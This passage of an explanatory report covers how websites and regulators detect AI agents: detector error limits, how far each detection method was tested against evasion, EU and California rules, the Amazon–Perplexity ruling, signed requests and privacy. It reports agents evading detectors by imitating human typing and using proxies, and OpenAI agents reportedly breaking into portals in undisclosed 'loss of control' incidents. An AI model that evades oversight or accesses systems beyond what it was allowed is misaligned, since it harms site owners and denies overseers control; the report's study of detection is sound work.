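If the distance were 0.05, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of people could catch at most 5.1% of agents, however it was designed. At a distance of 0, it could do no better than flagging visitors at random. Canale and Soulis built behavioural twins that reduce a detector to random guessing only if it ignores which service each program contacts. Agent Detector checks the service, so it could tell the twins from the agents. *Whose Agent Are You?* concedes that its method could not identify an agent that imitated a person perfectly.

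The inequality is mathematically true, but it doesn't guarantee that the distance will ever become small. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the gaps between a student's keystrokes were almost always longer than an agent's, so the distance was close to 1 for any agent that typed. The distance could shrink quickly once developers try to reduce it. Software can already imitate human typing well enough to reduce the accuracy of some detectors that weren't trained on that kind of imitation.

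Small differences also add up over a long visit. Suppose people do something in 50% of their actions and agents do it in 60%, and each action is independent of the others. One action reveals very little. After 100 actions, a detector could flag every visitor who had done it at least 56 times, which would catch about 82% of agents and wrongly flag about 14% of people. After 1,000 actions, a similar rule would catch more than 99.9% of agents and wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of people. An imitation that seems convincing at any moment may fail over a whole day. But real actions are not independent, so the evidence would build up more slowly than this, and few people perform 1,000 actions to book a flight.

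How much an agent loses by imitating a person depends heavily on its task. Working at human speed removes much of an agent's advantage for an operator who wants to copy a million pages or test thousands of stolen passwords, but someone booking one flight would hardly notice the delay. Fayolle and colleagues point out that AI agents already cost more to run than simple scrapers, which limits their large-scale use, though the researchers expect the gap to narrow.

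A defender can also ask for something the agent's developer didn't anticipate. A developer can more easily copy how people fill in familiar forms than how they would react to every possible page. Shibboleth's decoys benefit from this because they make an agent write several pieces of text before it has any sign that they will be compared with other models' writing. A shop has less freedom to make strange requests, since every one will also annoy its customers.

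The argument is therefore most convincing when an agent makes a short, ordinary visit in its user's own browser, where the site has little evidence and no good reason to set a trap. It is much less convincing when an operator runs thousands of visits from the cloud, or when an attacker has to work through an unfamiliar system.

### How much evasion has each method faced?

The table ranks the methods by how much researchers have tested them against evasion in the work described so far. Researchers know more about how the higher-ranked methods fail, but those methods aren't necessarily harder to evade.

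| Rank | Method | Evasion tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checking the browser and connection for contradictions | Half a million visits from commercial bots designed to look human, and three stealth modes of AI tools | Exposed many disguises, but many bots still got through |
| 2 | Telling human from artificial typing by its timing | 12 kinds of artificial typing, but no AI agents | Worked on most kinds, much less well on some unfamiliar ones |
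| 3 | Identifying the model from clicks and timing | Random delays and a fixed procedure | Accuracy fell sharply, then recovered after retraining |
| 4 | Identifying the model with decoys | Six models told to give a false name | Declared names became almost useless, but writing still helped |
| 5 | Analysing encrypted traffic | Padding added for privacy, and extra text around prompts | Accuracy fell, but neither change was meant to hide an agent |
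| 6 | Telling agents from people by their behaviour on a page | None in the main experiments | Unknown |
| 6 | Searching a computer for agents | None by Canale and Soulis | Unknown |

Telling agents from people by their behaviour ties for last place against agents built to avoid detection, although it had some of the best scores against agents that weren't hiding. A website would also need this method most when an agent runs in its user's own browser.

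Even the top methods have not been tested against an opponent who keeps adapting. The commercial bots were already in use before Venugopalan and colleagues wrote their rules, so the bots' sellers had no chance to respond to the rules. Lugoloobi and colleagues let the detector adapt once to each disguise but didn't change the disguise afterward. They list tests against adaptive opponents as future work.

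## Can regulators and overseers rely on detection?

An airline can decide for itself how many mistakes to accept from its detector, but a regulator that acts on a detector's result may have to defend that result to the accused company and then to a judge.

### One detector, four uses

The airline's detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of other visitors. When one visitor in 500 is an agent, only about 16% of its alarms are correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how the alarms will be used.

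A regulator could use this detector to measure growth in agent traffic, as long as the false-positive rate stays steady. If agents' share of visitors doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the share flagged would rise from 1.19% to 1.38%. Across a million visits, that rise would be much too large to be chance, even though most flags would be wrong both before and after it. But a browser update that raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.19% would produce the same increase with no new agents.

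An investigator can also work with poor precision if they can check the flags. At ten minutes each, checking all 11,880 flags would take almost 2,000 hours. Checking a random 100 would take about 17 hours and find about 16 agents, which is plenty to start an inquiry.

Blocking is less forgiving, because it affects everyone the detector flags, including 9,980 visitors who aren't agents. Proof is harder still, because a court has to decide about one particular visit. In most American civil cases, the claimant has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. With recall r and false-positive rate f, a flag changes the odds that a visitor is an agent as follows:

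odds after the flag = odds before the flag × r / f

The odds start at 1 to 499 and the flag multiplies them by 95, which again gives a probability of 16%. A second test with the same error rates would raise it to about 95%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. They often wouldn't be, since a person who dictates text in a privacy browser could set off both.

| Use | What it requires | Is this detector good enough? |
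|---|---|---|
| Measuring agent traffic | Error rates that are known and stable | Yes, if somebody keeps rechecking them |
| Starting an investigation | Leads that somebody can check at a reasonable cost | Yes, for a sample of flags |
| Blocking visitors | Very few false alarms, and a quick remedy for people wrongly blocked | No, for most sites |
| Proving a breach | Strong evidence about one event, who was responsible and often what they intended | No |

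American federal judges can also consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. None of the agent detectors described so far has a well-measured error rate in ordinary traffic, so a defence lawyer could easily challenge evidence based on them.

### The duty to tell people

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are interacting with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

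The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this duty applies to agents. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission approved a draft on 20 July and was to adopt it formally once translations were ready.

The Commission expects an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or negotiates contracts to disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. A provider that can't tell in advance whether its agent will deal with people should design it to disclose itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Exchanges between machines are exempt if their output isn't intended to reach a person.

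An agent that emails the airline's staff about a refund therefore has to disclose what it is. If it fills in a booking form that only software will process, it probably doesn't have to tell the airline anything. Article 50(1) protects people rather than websites, so it is of limited use to site owners. A signed request wouldn't satisfy the duty to inform the airline's staff, since the Commission considers machine-readable marks insufficient on their own when people can't perceive them.

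A regulator can check a known product without a detector by giving the agent a task that involves writing to somebody and then reading the message. Detection is more useful when nobody knows which product is involved, for example when a forum's owner suspects that an undeclared agent is running several accounts. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, and the forum's records could support such a complaint without having to prove the breach.

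Article 50(2) of the Act also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that this delay didn't apply to the duty to disclose an interaction with AI. A mark in a forum post could show that a model generated the text, but a person might still have pasted it there.

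The agents that used a German wiki as a message board may well fall outside Article 50(1), although a moderator had to deal with their posts. The duty applies only to systems intended to interact with people, and OpenAI had not meant its agents to write on the internet. The Act also excludes research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

### California's bot law

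California has had a law about undeclared bots since 2019, but it covers much less than its name suggests. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a case has to establish all of the following:

- somebody used a bot to communicate with a person in California online
- they intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity
- they did so to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the communication
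- their aim was to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote

Clear disclosure that the account is a bot is a complete defence. A detector could help with the first item but provides almost no information about the other three.

Even the first item may be hard to establish for an agent working in its user's own account. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". If a traveller has booked flights by hand for years and then asks Claude for Chrome to make one booking, their account probably doesn't meet that definition. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have amended the law, stalled in committee that August.

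### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over the Comet browser became a test of whether a website can use computer-crime law to keep agents out. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a federal district court ordered Perplexity in March 2026 to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, cancelled that order and returned the case to the district court.

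Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To win a civil claim under it, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judges concluded that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all. The Comet browser runs on the shopper's own machine and requests Amazon's pages from there. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. In the judges' view, the shopper was accessing Amazon, using Comet as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

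The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026), and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Amazon tried again to block Perplexity, but on 10 September the appeals court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

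The dispute in this case was about who was accessing Amazon's computers, so even a perfect detector of Comet would not have decided it. But evidence about where an agent runs could matter in a later case. ChatGPT Agent runs on a computer that OpenAI hosts, so a court might decide that OpenAI is accessing a shop's computers. If so, the simple connection evidence that identifies cloud agents would have some legal weight, while local agents would be harder both to detect and to challenge under this law.

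A provider's legal position could also depend on what it does to help users avoid blocks. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce seats. Goldman says RMG also relayed purchase requests through many internet addresses to reduce blocking. Some providers of cloud agents advertise residential proxies that do something similar, so they may be in a weaker position than Perplexity.

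The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, but its dispute would then be with the customer rather than the agent's developer. Amazon would have to decide which customers had used an agent, and if it relied on typing and pointer data, it might close the account of someone who shops by dictation. Perplexity's servers receive the screenshots and send the instructions, so its records, if it kept any, would be much better evidence than anything Amazon could infer from the visit.

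### Incident reports

California's SB 53 (text published by Counsel Stack) requires developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

California's frontier AI law sets a very high threshold for reportable incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also reportable, but an analysis by the California State Assembly defines that as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal falls far below these thresholds. *California's first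 AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack either. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, as reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Outside detection could still make a law like this work better. The 15 days start only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that rarely searches its logs has less to report. If an outsider sent the company dates, addresses and copies of requests, it would be harder for the company to say later that it hadn't known.

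SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The reporting form has to cover whether the incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider often can't know. Developers' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated. A researcher who found strange web requests therefore couldn't use the reports to check whether a developer had already disclosed the incident.

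California is meanwhile trying litigation. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November under public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The suit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its systems in at least 80 undisclosed incidents. If the case goes ahead, the state could demand OpenAI's logs as evidence, which no outside detector could provide.

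### What a signature leaves out

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers three ways to make agents more visible: identifiers that show which agent, if any, is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring of what agents do, and logs of their activity. Sites can already check signed requests, but these cover only part of what identifiers would.

The gap is clearest for companies that rent out browsers. Lee explains that Cloudflare's "signed agents" category is for agents directed by their end users, and that the platform they run on signs the requests. A signature from Browserbase, for example, shows that a request came through Browserbase, but not which customer built the agent, which model it uses or who gave it the task. A regulator would have to ask Browserbase for that information.

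The Commission's guidelines go further and expect an agent to disclose whom it is acting for. They suggest agents could prove this with electronic credentials kept in the EU's digital identity wallets, which can also record what somebody has authorised an agent to do. Such a credential would give the airline much more information than a signature does, including details the traveller might prefer to keep private.

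### Do signing and detection need each other?

Arguably, neither signing nor detection works well alone. Signing lets honest operators identify themselves to sites. Detection gives the others a reason to sign, because an agent that tries to go unnoticed risks being caught.

How strong that reason is depends on two numbers. Let a be the share of sites that admit signed agents, and q the share that would detect and refuse the same agent if it didn't sign. An unsigned agent gets into 1 − q of the sites, so an operator who cares only about access should sign if

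a > 1 − q

About 21% of sites refused the client that Chen and colleagues called ChatGPT-User. If sites treated signed agents the same way, a, the share of sites that admit a signed agent, would be about 0.79. Signing would then increase an agent's access only if q, the share of sites that could catch it unsigned, were above 21%. That seems achievable for a cloud agent with an unusual fingerprint. But OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence in the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, so q may be close to zero for them. In that case, signing would only reduce the number of sites they can access.

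Detection therefore puts the most pressure on agents that are already easy to recognise. To get the operators of other agents to sign, sites would have to offer something extra, such as faster pages or permission to complete a payment, or lawmakers would have to require signing. Neither would persuade a criminal, who could also sign with a new key from a newly registered domain, so sites would have to judge signers by their record as well as their signatures.

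Signing also makes an unsigned visitor that a detector flags less likely to be an agent, because fewer of the unsigned visitors are agents. If three quarters of the airline's 2,000 agents signed their requests, only 500 would remain for the detector to find, among the same 998,000 other visitors. It would catch agents at the same rate as before, finding 475 of them, and would wrongly flag the same 9,980 others, but its precision would fall from 16% to less than 5%.

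### Privacy and monitoring at work

A site that uses fingerprinting to detect agents has to fingerprint its human visitors too. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires a site to get consent before it reads information stored on a visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor asked for. A bank that checks for stolen passwords can reasonably argue that fingerprinting is necessary, but a publisher that wants to charge machines for articles has a weaker argument. If the publisher has to ask for consent first, an agent can refuse to be fingerprinted.

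Behavioural records are sensitive too, because a log of hesitations, corrections and unusual navigation might reveal a disability.

For employees, being detected can have more serious consequences. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI at work. Many of them may not have known what was allowed. IBM found that only 37% of organisations that had suffered a data breach had policies to manage AI or detect unapproved use of it. An employer that disciplines people based on a scan could be punishing them for something it had never prohibited.

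Agent Detector shows employees a notice, so they at least learn about the monitoring and can object if the program has wrongly flagged them. An organisation that finds an unapproved tool needn't ban it. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unapproved systems in which organisations phased out some, replaced others and officially adopted the rest.

Identifiers would also make users less anonymous. If agents have to disclose whom they act for, someone who posts on a forum under a pseudonym could have to give it up to use an agent there. The problem would be smaller if the identifier showed only that an accountable person existed and revealed the name only under a court order, but somebody would still have to hold the names.

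### Who decides which agents may act?

Anyone can check a Web Bot Auth signature, but many site owners will leave the decision to a company such as Cloudflare. Operators apply to join Cloudflare's list, and their agents have to comply with its policy. Its larger customers can then set one rule for everything on the list. This is convenient and probably safer than having thousands of sites keep their own lists. But a few companies could then decide which agents can do business on much of the web, and a small developer's new agent would need their approval before it could compete with ChatGPT.

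A large shop has similar power over its own site. If Amazon admits one company's assistant and refuses another's, the decision affects which assistant its customers will choose, even if Amazon made it for security reasons.

Some of Perplexity's supporters, including Mozilla and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, see the case as one about users' freedom. According to Rijo's description of their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the assistant analyses a page that the browser has already displayed on the user's own computer. One could argue from this that the user should choose what software reads the page and clicks its buttons. People already let password managers fill in forms and screen readers navigate for them, and some cannot shop online without such tools. The appeals judges gave this side some support when they wrote that an injunction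 "would impair consumer choice".

Amazon argued that an agent does far more than a browser that passively displays pages. It had also made clear that it didn't want agents on its site, and Goldman asks why the law shouldn't back that preference. Goldman accepts that site owners need to be able to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more control than they need.

The user's case is strongest when the agent does something its user could have done by hand, at roughly the same scale. It is much weaker when somebody sends a thousand agents to reserve every cheap seat. The airline can deal with many of these problems without detecting agents, by setting rules that apply equally to people and agents. It can limit how many seats one customer may hold, restrict how often anyone may search, and ask every customer to confirm a payment.

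### Evidence that would hold up

Public records can mislead when nobody has released an agent's logs. In 2026, Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare portal. Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) examined archived copies of the portal's code. The code sent visitors to an entrance that needed no login, and the portal routinely saved chart images to its own server, which might have explained the files the agent had reportedly written. This careful analysis made an innocent explanation plausible, but OpenAI's email to the agency, published later, described its model running instructions on the server. Only the logs could show what the agent had done there, since the archived code was a record of how the portal worked.

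The most convincing evidence would be matching logs from the developer and the site. If the developer's logs show its agent requesting an unusual address, and the site's logs show the same request at the same second, nobody has to rely on typing rhythms or fingerprints. The developer's logs can also identify the model, the task and the account.

Both sides would have to keep their logs long enough to compare them. OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened, so a site that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had nothing left to compare. The earliest of the suspected agent scans on urlquery.net took place about ten months before researchers published them. Keeping logs for a year would have covered both cases, but storing a year of every visitor's addresses and page views is a serious privacy risk. The case for long retention is much stronger for a developer's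 training and evaluation runs, which often involve no customer and can still affect other people's websites, as happened in 2026.

Outsiders who can't see a developer's logs can still believe its admission that an agent was its own, because the admission can only cause the developer trouble. They have less reason to believe a denial, since the developer may not have searched thoroughly or may be using a narrow definition of an incident. A regulator with the power to inspect the logs could check either claim.

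A shared register of fingerprints would help investigators find out which developer to ask. It would need to record the product, version, harness and model behind each fingerprint, the tasks used to collect it and the date, because a fingerprint can change with any of them. It should also record how many people have the same fingerprint, which researchers have rarely measured. If one person in a thousand had it, a million human visits would include about 1,000 false matches. Evasive operators could use a public register to learn what to change, and hostile sites could use it to choose their prompt injections. Restricting access would reduce both risks but make it harder for an accused operator to challenge a match.
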